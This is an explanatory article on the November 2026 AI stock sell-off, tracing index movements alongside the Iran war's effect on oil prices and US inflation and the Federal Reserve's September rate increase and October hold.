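# Interest rates, the Federal Reserve and the Iran war in the AI stock crash of November 2026

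## What happened to AI stocks in November 2026, and what was the economic setting?

The AI stock crash of November 2026 was a steep fall in the share prices of companies that build, supply or finance artificial intelligence. The first of two slides reached its worst point on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, and the second ran from 12 to 20 November. Shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia fell furthest, along with those of companies that build data centres or rent out their computing power. At the time, the United States was at war with Iran, inflation was high and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was considering further interest rate increases.

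How much of the crash the war and interest rates explain is disputed. Katie Martin of the Financial Times argued that an early end to the war could reverse the crash, which would be true only if the war had caused much of it. Testing that idea requires knowing which shares fell, on which days, and what else moved at the same time.

Most accounts of the crash use stock indexes, which track the combined price of many shares. The Nasdaq Composite covers every share on the Nasdaq exchange, where most big technology companies trade, and the Nasdaq 100 covers the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies from all industries. The older Dow Jones Industrial Average has only 30 companies and is less weighted towards technology. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite weight each company by its market value, so a few very large AI companies can pull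 the index down on a day when most shares rise, as happened more than once in the autumn of 2026.

### From the October record to the fall of 5 November

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record high on 6 October. Earlier in the year, the index had gone through a correction in March, climbed to new records in June, come close to another correction in late July and then recovered, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*. Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of at least 20% a bear market.

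Large daily losses began in mid-October. On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite fell 694 points, or 2.6%, to 26,008.86, although most US shares rose and the Dow edged up. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) linked the recent swings in AI shares to worries that high interest rates threatened the boom. On 30 October the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.33%. The market analyst Jim Bianco ranked that day's AI sell-off as the seventh-largest in two years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026).

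In the elections of 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, including that of Texas, where many of the largest data centres are planned. Stocks rallied broadly at first. On 4 November the Dow rose 1,569 points, or 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. The S&P 500 gained 1.6% to 7,688.62, and oil fell more than 8%. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, noted that some AI stocks were already falling. Nvidia lost 3%. Vistra, a power producer, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which supplies data-centre equipment, fell 13%. Amazon, Meta and Google rose, on the theory that limits on data-centre construction would leave them with more cash.

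That theory no longer fit the market a day later. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, dropped 5.28% overnight, and on 5 November the selling in New York spread to nearly everything. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, ending near 7,350, and the Dow lost all of the previous day's gain. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, counted this as the Composite's fifth fall of more than 500 points since mid-October. The Composite was now in a correction, nearly 12% below its record.

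Stocks closely tied to data-centre construction fell the most. An index of chipmakers fell about 12%, with Nvidia down 9% and Advanced Micro Devices down 17%. CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10% and 15%. Both are neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power and usually borrow heavily to build it. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, each fell 2.2%. Most reports, including CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026), named fear of Democratic limits on data centres as the trigger.

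### How much money investors lost on 5 November

Estimates of the day's loss in dollars differ, partly because they cover different groups of shares. The Straits Times reported a loss of $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, while a CNN article carried by KSL gave the same figure for the Nasdaq Composite. Neither article shows how the figure was calculated, but it more likely refers to the Nasdaq 100, because Reuters reported it directly beside that index's 6.4% fall. The Composite also contains every company in the Nasdaq 100 and thousands of smaller ones, so its total loss should have been somewhat larger on a day of such widespread selling.

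The higher figures cover the entire US stock market. The $3 trillion in Gioino's headline was the loss across all US stocks before trading ended. The Financial Times estimated a loss of $3.2 trillion for the full session, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*. If that estimate and the Nasdaq 100 figure are both right, 100 companies accounted for more than three-quarters of the market's loss.

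### The partial recovery and the second slide

The next day, 6 November, the Nasdaq 100 rose 1.4% and the S&P 500 rose 0.3%, while Japan's Nikkei and South Korea's Kospi each fell about 6%. By 13 November the S&P 500 had regained more than half of its 5 November loss and was back at about 7,562, and the Nasdaq Composite was back at about 25,136. These levels come from adding the next week's losses to the closing prices in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

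The index was already falling again. It dropped on seven trading days in a row, from 12 to 20 November, its longest losing streak since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. On Thursday 19 November, the S&P 500 fell 2%, and more than 90% of its members declined. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, began trading on the stock market that day and got a strong welcome from investors.

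The indexes fell further on Friday, but the losses were concentrated in technology. The S&P 500 fell 3.7% to 6,910.39, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% to 22,617.73, which wiped out its gain for the year. Most shares outside technology rose, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Anthropic lost 9.1%, to $88.30, but stayed above its offering price of $83. Nvidia closed 13.8% lower. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had lost his post as chief executive earlier in the month in a scandal over advanced chips that ended up in China, and its shares had fallen more than 25% since the scandal broke. Some of Friday's decline in the indexes therefore came from Nvidia's own troubles, magnified by its weight in them.

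The S&P 500 was now in a correction, about 11.6% below its own record, also set on 6 October. It had lost 8.6% over the week, and the Nasdaq Composite had lost 10%. The Dow also entered a correction, and the Nasdaq 100 briefly fell into a bear market during Friday's trading, according to a UPI report cited in Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

On 21 November the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published a much larger figure in *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026). The headline and summary don't give the figure's source or the period it covers. The summary mentions the sharpest weekly loss for US stocks in more than 18 months, which suggests the figure covers the week of 16 to 20 November. The Financial Times' estimate for 5 November implies that US shares were worth roughly $73 trillion before the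 crash, so a weekly fall of 8.6% would come to about $6 trillion, and Asian and European losses would have to make up the rest. The figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and it should not be used to measure the crash.

### The rebound and the close on 4 December

AI shares rebounded sharply the following week. On Monday 23 November Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang, and relieved investors pushed AI shares up, but they fell back over the next two days. On Wednesday, when new figures added to worries about inflation, the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before closing only 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite gained 2.3% on 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, called the week Wall Street's strongest in more than a year. Even so, with one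 trading day left in the month, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December, amid news about OpenAI's revenue. The company, which makes ChatGPT, was bringing in about $50 billion a year at its November pace, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%, a day after senators questioned Huang about the diverted chips. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An hour before the close, more S&P 500 stocks were up than down.

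| Close on | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | 26,009 | 7,663 | 52,868 | ABC News |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 7,562 | 52,348 | ABC News, by addition |
| 19 November | 23,879 | 7,176 | 49,097 | ABC News |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 6,910 | 48,147 | NPR |
| 25 November | 23,586 | 7,183 | 50,183 | ABC News |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 7,298 | 50,781 | Reuters |
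| 4 December | 24,187 | 7,297 | 50,761 | Xinhua |

At the close on 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite was about 7% above its low of 20 November and up about 4% for the year. The S&P 500 was less than 7% below its record. Some companies had done far worse. Oracle, which has committed to vast data-centre spending, was at its lowest price in more than three years.

### The war, inflation and the Federal Reserve

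The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war was still going on in early December. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, had swung between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel since the attack, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). It closed at $92.57 on 20 November and $91.63 on 4 December, so oil was below $100 during the second slide. US inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. The Fed had raised interest rates in September, held them steady in October and was due to meet again on 8 and 9 December.

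The Fed steers the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. It sets the rate as a range, which was 3.75% to 4% after September. Other borrowing costs tend to move with the rate. A higher rate works against inflation by making loans more expensive and slowing the economy. It also puts downward pressure on the prices of stocks and other investments, as Associated Press explained. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the range. Its 12 voting members are the Fed's governors and a changing group of the presidents of its regional banks. They usually move the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, or 25 basis points, at a time.

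The Fed has less control over Treasury yields. A Treasury yield is the annual return an investor gets from lending to the US government at today's bond price. If a bond will pay $105 in a year, a buyer earns 5% by paying $100 for it, but just under 4% by paying $101. So when investors rush to buy government bonds, prices rise and yields fall. Yields on ten-year bonds matter a great deal to companies because lenders use them as a starting point when setting rates on long loans.

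The ten-year yield was about 5% through much of the crash, but it dropped on the worst days. It fell to 4.84% on 5 November, its lowest in two months, then climbed back to 5.04% by 19 November and dropped to 4.93% the next day. On 4 December it fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, partly because of a report that US employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Any explanation of the crash through interest rates has to account for investors buying government bonds for safety while they sold AI shares.

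Lenders to a company want more than the Treasury yield because the company might not pay them back. The extra is a risk premium, the part of a price or return that compensates for something bad that may happen. CoreWeave is an extreme example. On 5 November, the annual cost of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, The Straits Times reported. That is about $127 for every $1,000 of debt. For the chipmaker Intel, the equivalent was about $15, also a record. Oil prices can also include a risk premium when buyers fear that fighting will cut off supplies.

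## How did the Iran war raise oil prices and US inflation?

The Iran war raised oil prices by cutting supplies from the Persian Gulf and making buyers fear larger cuts. Higher oil prices made petrol much more expensive in the United States, and petrol accounted for about one percentage point of the 3.7% inflation rate in September 2026. Higher fuel costs then began to raise fares, delivery charges and food prices.

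### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Tankers leaving the Persian Gulf have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel along Iran's coast. About 20 million barrels of oil a day went through it in 2024, close to a fifth of world consumption, according to Pringle's *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady* (2026). Iran closed the strait to most shipping after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Brent crude had averaged roughly $70 a barrel in 2025. In April it briefly passed $120, according to Gulf Times' *Six months of war* (2026), a Reuters report.

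Economists call a sudden loss like this a supply shock, which raises prices and slows output at the same time. Drivers, airlines and factories can't quickly switch to another fuel, so when the world loses even a few per cent of its oil supply, the price has to rise a long way before people use that much less.

Prices would have risen further if the world had gone without a fifth of its oil for months, but governments, oil companies and consumers made up much of the shortfall. In March the members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, pledged a record release from their emergency reserves. Offshore Engineer's *Oil Prices Tumble Nearly 4% as US-Iran Peace Hopes Grow* (2026) reports an estimate by the head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company that the world had drained nearly 1 billion barrels from its stocks by early November. That is about 4 million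 barrels for each day of the war.

High prices also cut consumption. The IEA expects world demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026 and five producers in the Americas, led by the United States, to raise output by 1.6 million, according to gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026). Saudi Arabia sent crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, and some tankers passed through the strait with their tracking signals off.

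In early October, The Irish Times' *How much longer can the world absorb the Iran war shock?* (2026) described the disruption as "surprisingly manageable so far". But by late November the US emergency oil reserve had fallen to 270.5 million barrels, its lowest level since August 1982, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026). That left the country with less protection against another disruption.

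### Talks, threats and the October peak

From the summer onwards, oil prices fell when peace looked more likely and rose when it looked less likely. Brent fell in June and climbed back above $100 on 23 July. It then fell 16% in five days as talks between the United States and Iran picked up (Cabral, 2026, *Brent oil slides more than 6% as US-Iran talks gain steam*). In late August, talks between Iran and Oman and a halt to US strikes brought the price close to a one-month low (Cabral, 2026, *Oil nears one-month low on 'constructive' Oman-Iran talks*).

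The strait did not reopen when the bombing halted. By autumn, Iran was attacking tankers there, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Yemen's Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, were striking Saudi oil facilities. Crude rose above $100 again on 7 October, the day after the Nasdaq Composite's record close.

The oil price then swung widely. On 26 October it fell more than 6% on hopes of diplomacy, according to Euronews' *Oil plunges over 6% as Iran diplomacy seemingly gathers pace* (2026). Three days later Brent was near $115, up 11% for the month, according to The Straits Times' *Oil declines as traders parse signs of fresh diplomacy on Iran* (2026). On 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, Brent reached about $118.

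The $118 was the price of the Brent futures contract closest to delivery. Traders mostly buy and sell Brent through futures, which are contracts for oil to be delivered in a particular month. The next contract closed at about $113 on the same day, judging by Offshore Engineer's figures for the following Monday. Such differences probably explain why the Associated Press put the top of Brent's wartime range at only about $114.

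### Whether lost supply or fear drove the October price

Pringle gave the more familiar explanation for the high price, that the war had disrupted supplies from the Gulf while the war in Ukraine disrupted supplies from Russia, another major producer. The economist Robin Brooks (2026) disagreed, writing in *Markets on the Eve of War* on 31 October that Gulf oil exports had already returned to pre-war levels, yet Brent cost as much as it had at the worst points earlier in the year.

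On this view, the difference was a risk premium. The investors Brooks met that week asked whether the United States was about to resume bombing Iran, how long a campaign would last and whether it would hit more of Iran's oil facilities. Brooks interpreted the fall in share prices in much the same way.

Shipping figures suggest that Gulf oil exports had not fully recovered by November. The ship-tracking company Vortexa found that Gulf loadings of crude and refined products were a little above 80% of their pre-war level that month, and slightly higher in October, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). Analysts at the bank ANZ put Gulf crude exports at 12.5 million barrels a day in late November and called them weak.

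These counts may be too low, because trackers can miss tankers that switch off their signals, and the oil that Saudi Arabia pipes to the Red Sea isn't loaded in the Gulf. Production figures show a smaller drop. OPEC+, the group of exporters that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, pumped 41.23 million barrels a day in October, which was 97% of its February output, or about 1.3 million barrels a day less. But the group also includes countries far from the Gulf, so output in the Gulf could have fallen by more than the group's total did.

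Brooks has a stronger case on the world market as a whole. The IEA had forecast a shortage for the last three months of 2026, but on 13 November it changed that to a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day, gCaptain reported. JPMorgan had already estimated a surplus of 1.4 million barrels a day for October. If those estimates are right, the world was producing more oil than it used in the month Brent reached $118.

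The fall in oil prices in November also favours the fear explanation. Brent fell almost 19% that month, although Gulf loadings slipped slightly from October. On 2 November it dropped 7.6% as Iranian officials spoke of room for dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Futures Drop 7.63% as Iran Signals Ongoing Diplomatic Contacts* (2026). On 4 November, the day after the elections, oil fell by more than 8%. Investors were relieved that Trump did not step up military action after the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Oil notches first weekly gain in November on supply fears* (2026). No large new supply arrived on either day. The two drops probably took Brent below $100 before AI shares crashed on 5 November.

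The more heavily traded contract fell from about $113 at the end of October to about $90 at the end of November, which was still $20 above the 2025 average. If the fall came from fading fear, then fear accounted for roughly half of October's increase over that average. The true share could be lower, because better news about supply also helped bring prices down in November, or higher, because buyers in December were still paying something for the risk of new attacks.

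Oil also remained scarce. On 30 November a barrel in the contract closest to delivery cost about $5 more than one in the next contract, about the same gap as a month earlier. A gap like that usually means oil is short now and traders expect more of it later, although prices can be unusual on a contract's last day. So Brooks was probably right that fear drove the final surge in October, but probably wrong that supply was back to normal.

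### The war and the oil price in early December

On 1 November, Iran's negotiators left talks in Doha, where Qatar was mediating between the two sides. An official briefed on the meeting told Reuters that difficulties in the negotiations were not the reason they left. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States would have to accept Iran's conditions before full talks could resume.

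Trump held off on new strikes after the elections, and oil was still falling on signs of diplomacy on 24 November, according to The Irish Times' *Oil extends decline on signs of continuing US-Iran diplomacy* (2026). But he had told Reuters on 19 November that he would discuss possible strikes after 1 January, EconoTimes' *Trump Says He’ll Discuss Possible Iran Strikes After Jan. 1* (2026) reported. A few days later he said he was inclined to resume them after the new year if there was no deal, according to a NewsNation report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Warns Iran Strikes Could Resume in New Year* (2026).

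On 26 November the US military disabled a commercial ship that was trying to get through the US blockade. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader said the country would keep the strait shut. The British agency that monitors shipping in the area counted seven incidents in the last week of November, up from four the week before, although more ships were making the crossing. The Houthis said they had attacked Ras Tanura, Saudi Arabia's largest refinery and a major export port, and then the port of Jeddah and two gas facilities.

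On 1 December Trump said that the US no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran. Brent rose 4.8% that day to $94.79, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). It then fell to $91.63 by 4 December, as US crude stocks grew and the weak jobs report made traders expect less demand.

Forecasts for 2027 differ widely because they make different assumptions about the Gulf. Goldman Sachs said on 1 November that Brent could reach $140 if Gulf output stayed 3.5 million barrels a day below its 2025 average. The IEA expects Gulf output to keep recovering, which would help create a world surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day. ANZ's analysts thought Brent could pass $100 again without a major escalation, but only if more evidence emerged that oil wasn't reaching buyers.

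### How much of US inflation comes from petrol

Higher oil prices reach American households first through petrol. In early November a gallon cost about a dollar more than at the start of the war, according to an NPR report cited in Inquisitr's *U.S. consumer prices rise 0.4%, above economists' 0.3% forecast* (2026). A barrel holds 42 US gallons, so each extra $10 on a barrel of crude adds about 24 cents to a gallon. In mid-November Brent was about $26 above its 2025 average, which accounts for roughly 60 cents of the dollar increase. Shortages of refined fuel and the delay before cheaper crude lowers pump prices probably explain part of the rest.

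The Consumer Price Index (CPI), the main measure of US inflation, tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. Its monthly changes have closely followed oil prices. The CPI rose 0.17% in January, before the war, and 0.87% in March, the war's first full month, according to *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026). It fell 0.42% in June, when oil was getting cheaper, and rose 0.65% in September. Twelve-month inflation was 3.4% in July and August and 3.7% in September.

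Petrol's contribution to the yearly rate is its share of household spending multiplied by its price increase. Petrol makes up about 3% of the CPI basket, and it cost 34.2% more in September than a year earlier:

0.03 × 34.2% ≈ 1.0 percentage point

Petrol therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the 3.7% inflation. If its share of the basket was 2.5% or 3.5%, its contribution would be 0.9 or 1.2 percentage points. Prices for everything else rose by about 2.75% on average, so inflation would have been above the Fed's 2% target even if petrol prices hadn't risen.

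There is no official yearly CPI rate for October 2026 because the 2025 government shutdown left the Labor Department without prices for October 2025, according to CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows*. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, filled the gap with rough estimates and got a yearly rate of 4% (Rugaber 2026, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*). He put core inflation, which excludes volatile food and energy prices, at 2.8%.

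The Commerce Department's separate price index, which the Fed uses for its inflation target, rose 3.8% in the year to October, according to The New Indian Express' *Inflation remains uncomfortably high despite a retreat in gas prices* (2026).

| Increase over 12 months | September 2026 | October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 3.7% | about 4% (estimate) | Rugaber |
| Core CPI | 2.6% | about 2.8% (estimate) | Rugaber |
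| Commerce Department index | 3.6% | 3.8% | The New Indian Express |
| Core Commerce Department index | 3.1% | 3.3% | The New Indian Express |
| Petrol | 34.2% | more than 37% | Pringle; Rugaber |

By October, petrol was no longer the main reason that inflation was rising. Its contribution to the yearly rate grew by only about 0.1 points from September, while the rate rose by about 0.3 points on Trezzi's estimate. Month on month, petrol prices rose 9.2% in September and accounted for about half of that month's rise in the CPI. In October they rose about 1% and accounted for roughly a tenth. Housing costs accounted for more than 30% of October's rise in the CPI.

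The average price of petrol then fell from $4.37 a gallon in early October to $3.98 on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Rises 0.4% in October as Average Gas Drops Below $4* (2026). That should lower the inflation figure for November. From March 2027, the yearly comparison will be with petrol prices that had already risen because of the war. If petrol stays at its current price, most of its contribution to annual inflation will then disappear.

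### How fuel costs reach other prices

Airlines, bus companies and delivery firms buy a lot of fuel, so they are among the first to raise prices when fuel prices rise. Rugaber reported that air fares, public transport and delivery services became more expensive in October. Core inflation leaves out petrol but includes these services, so it doesn't fully exclude the war's effects.

Food prices take longer to rise, because fuel is only one of several costs between the farm and the shop. Lorries run on diesel, which has risen more sharply than crude, both because the war with Iran reduced exports from the Gulf and because Ukrainian attacks put Russian refineries out of action. US grocery prices rose 0.4% in October, and restaurant prices rose 0.5%, their biggest monthly increase since January 2024. Rugaber suggested that higher transport costs may have contributed to both increases.

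Some companies absorb higher fuel costs instead of passing them on to customers. National Tree Company, an American importer of artificial Christmas trees, was paying more for diesel in November. Its chief executive, Chris Butler, said it would not raise prices again in 2026 because customers were already spending less on trees.

The closure of the strait also disrupted fertiliser shipments. This affects prices even more slowly, because farmers use fertiliser months before they sell a crop, so a shortage in one season can raise food prices in the next. World food prices reached their highest level in more than three years in July, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and experts quoted by Gulf Times expected most of the effect to come later. They also pointed to El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that can damage harvests, and to new disruption of grain shipments from the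 war in Ukraine. JPMorgan estimated that a strong El Niño alone could add about 0.7% to global food inflation at its peak.

None of this has to cause lasting inflation. When oil prices rise and stay high, overall prices rise to a new level and can then settle. But if workers ask for higher pay to keep up, and companies raise prices because they expect their own costs to keep rising, inflation can continue after oil has stopped climbing.

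The evidence from the autumn is mixed. Trezzi described inflation in October as "broad, persistent, a little bit everywhere". Core prices on the Commerce Department's measure rose 0.3% for the third month in a row, a pace of nearly 4% a year. But tariffs, strong consumer spending and the cost of computer chips also pushed prices up, so the war can't account for the whole increase. Pay may also have become less of a worry. Unemployment was still low, at about 4%, but employers cut more jobs than they added in November, and workers usually find it harder to win large pay rises when hiring is weak.

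## Why did the Fed raise rates in September and hold them in October?

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026 to stop the jump in energy prices from spreading to other prices. It held them steady in October because most voting officials wanted more information before deciding on another increase. The October decision was "a close call", according to minutes quoted by Rogers (2026) in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*.

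### Why oil shocks are hard for central banks

Higher interest rates fight inflation by slowing spending. This works well when excess spending is pushing up prices, but badly against a supply shock, because higher rates can't produce oil or reopen the Strait of Hormuz. They can only reduce demand, and more expensive oil may already be slowing the economy.

Many central bankers therefore prefer to look through a supply shock, which means not raising rates in response to inflation they expect to be temporary. Suppose the price of petrol rises, adding one percentage point to inflation this year, and then stays at its new level. Next year it adds nothing, so inflation falls by a point without a rate increase. A rate increase takes a year or more to have its full effect, so much of that effect would come after petrol had stopped adding to inflation, and some people would lose their jobs for very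 little benefit.

Higher oil prices also reduce the need for rate rises, because households that pay more for petrol have less to spend on other things. This argument was weaker in the United States than in countries that import most of their oil. US energy exports reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, so American producers were gaining from the disruption even though drivers were paying more for petrol.

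A central bank can safely leave rates alone after a shock only if the price rise doesn't spread to pay and other prices. Expectations of inflation can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects 4% inflation will tend to raise its own prices by about that much. By the time this is obvious in the figures, the central bank may need much higher rates to stop it.

In 2021 the pandemic disrupted supply chains while government payments increased spending, and prices rose quickly. Fed officials called the inflation "transitory" and kept their rate near zero until March 2022. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil and food prices, and US inflation peaked at 9.1% that June. The Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. Strong demand caused part of that inflation, so the episode only partly shows what happens when a central bank waits out a supply shock. But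 it left the Fed with less room to wait in 2026, when inflation had already been above its 2% target for more than five years.

### The path to the September increase

The federal funds rate began 2026 at 3.5% to 3.75%, and the Fed left it there when the war started. In March it said only that the war's effects on the US economy were uncertain. In April it attributed part of US inflation to energy prices (Federal Reserve, 2026). Three regional Fed presidents, Beth Hammack of Cleveland, Neel Kashkari of Minneapolis and Lorie Logan of Dallas, objected to the April statement because it still hinted at rate cuts.

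Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice as chairman, took over in May. The committee's decisions at his first four meetings were:

| Meeting ended | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Held at 3.5% to 3.75% | 12–0 |
| 29 July | Held at 3.5% to 3.75% | 9–3 |
| 16 September | Raised to 3.75% to 4% | Unanimous |
| 28 October | Held at 3.75% to 4% | 10–2 |

All five dissenting votes were for a higher rate. Nobody voted for a cut, although Trump had wanted one in June, as Kuttner (2026) noted in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts that month expected at least one increase by year-end. Trump called the June decision "all right". But according to California Insider's *Fed Leaves Rates Unchanged at Warsh’s 1st Meeting*, he found it "hard to believe" that the Fed might raise rates and said that doing so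 "keeps the country down".

On 1 July Warsh told a conference in Portugal that inflation risks had come down in recent weeks (Curran and Saraiva, 2026, *Warsh says inflation risks are down, vows price stability*). Oil prices had fallen in June, but Brent climbed back above $100 on 23 July. At the Fed's meeting six days later, Hammack, Kashkari and Logan dissented in favor of a 25-basis-point increase. No Fed chairman since 1970 had faced so many dissents so early in his tenure (Burns, 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*).

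Warsh took a harder line on 28 August at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He said the Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards its target "clearly and at sufficient speed", and that otherwise "we have work to do". Analysts had found his July press conference unconvincing, and Continuum Economics' *September FOMC Tightening Looks Likely After Warsh Speech* argued that the Fed would now risk its credibility if it didn't raise rates in September.

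The Fed raised rates on 16 September, against Trump's wishes, in its first increase since 2023. Pringle reported that Warsh said the aim was to prevent the effects of the supply shock from broadening out. Warsh was acting on the main exception to looking through a supply shock, the danger that one price rise leads to others, and was not claiming that higher rates would make oil cheaper. The European Central Bank had also raised its rate, citing inflationary pressure from the war.

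The rate increase was largely a precaution, because the figures available in September did not yet show energy costs spreading widely. The Fed's staff estimated that core inflation had stayed at 3.4% in August by the Commerce Department's measure, before a change in method lowered the figure slightly. That was well above target, but the staff attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year to tariffs and higher technology prices as well as the war. Pay was growing more slowly than a year earlier.

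The economist Robin Brooks had expected one or two officials to vote against the increase and the others to signal that it would be the last of the year. Instead, the median official forecast two increases in 2026, which left one more for October or December. In *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, Brooks (2026) took this to mean that the Fed would raise rates about once per quarter until it had reversed the three cuts it made in 2025.

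### The meeting of 28 October

Six weeks later, the committee voted to keep the range at 3.75% to 4%. It described economic growth as "strong", compared with "solid" in September, and said inflation remained elevated. It also said "the accumulation of more information" would help it decide how to bring inflation back to 2% (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). That line replaced one from September about getting inflation down sooner (Gioino, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, 2026).

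Warsh was upbeat about the September increase. He told reporters the overwhelming consensus was that the Fed's "monetary medicine is starting to work some", though officials had reached no firm conclusions, according to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Inflation had not fallen, but he said credit had become harder to get or more expensive for some businesses and households, and investors had become more careful about where they put their money. Higher rates have to affect borrowing before they can affect prices, so this was an early sign of progress. Warsh called financial conditions "tighter" but added, "I'm unwilling and unable to call them tight".

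Warsh also said that officials had seen bouts of volatility in financial markets and were not surprised by them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). AI shares had already had several bad days that month. He did not suggest in his opening statement that falling share prices would make the Fed more cautious about raising rates. He described investors' greater care as a step towards longer-lasting growth and stable prices.

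Warsh did not say whether rates would rise in December. Central banks often hint at their next moves so that investors can adjust, which is known as forward guidance. The Fed dropped forward guidance from its statement at his first meeting, and he said the Fed shouldn't give it, according to CME Group's *US*, a summary of his June press conference. In July he said that investors were learning to "play the ball, not the referee" (Kitco News, *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee*, 2026). He seems to have meant that they should study the economy instead of the Fed's hints.

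Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, criticised this approach at Jackson Hole. He said that officials who decide at the last minute, without explaining how, avoid accountability for past mistakes, according to Semafor's *Warsh’s hawkish turn meets its skeptics*. The silence probably also made markets more sensitive to oil prices and inflation reports, because investors had little other guidance.

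### The two dissents

Hammack and Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, voted to raise rates by another 25 basis points. Hammack's vote surprised few people because she had dissented in July and had explained her views at a conference in Cleveland two weeks before the October meeting. Cook had never dissented in her four years at the Fed. Forecasters had thought Kashkari and Logan were more likely to join Hammack, but both voted to hold. The Fed's statement records what Cook and Hammack wanted, but not their reasons.

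Gioino's statement that a governor and a regional bank president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992 is wrong as worded. On 24 September 2002, Governor Edward Gramlich and Dallas Fed president Robert McTeer both voted against holding rates because they wanted a cut. The Federal Reserve (2002) listed both votes in its statement that day, and CNN/Money (2002) described them as unusual.

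The claim may still be true of joint dissents in favour of higher rates. Gioino's list of later dissents includes no such case, but it also omits the 2002 vote, so it isn't conclusive. The 1992 meeting was unusual because one governor and one president dissented in favour of an immediate cut, while another governor and president dissented in the opposite direction.

The 10–2 vote made the committee look more united than it was. Only 12 of the 19 officials who take part in the discussion vote. According to the minutes, "some" officials supported an increase in October, and a "vast majority" worried that inflation could persist even if petrol kept getting cheaper and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed minutes*). So most of those who preferred to wait were also worried about inflation, and they disagreed with Cook and Hammack mainly about when to act.

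### The arguments for waiting, raising rates and looking through

The officials who wanted to wait had good reasons. The September increase was six weeks old, too recent to have affected prices much. Long-term inflation expectations had been stable in September, at levels consistent with the 2% target. Average hourly pay had risen only 3.1% in the year to August, less than prices, so workers were not yet winning the large pay rises that could keep inflation going. The oil price was also moving by several dollars a barrel on news of diplomacy, and a few more weeks might show whether it would stay high.

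Waiting also carried little risk. Delaying a 25-basis-point increase by six weeks saves a borrower about $29 on a $100,000 loan whose rate follows the Fed's. Such a short delay can hardly change the path of inflation unless people take it as a sign that the Fed is losing its resolve.

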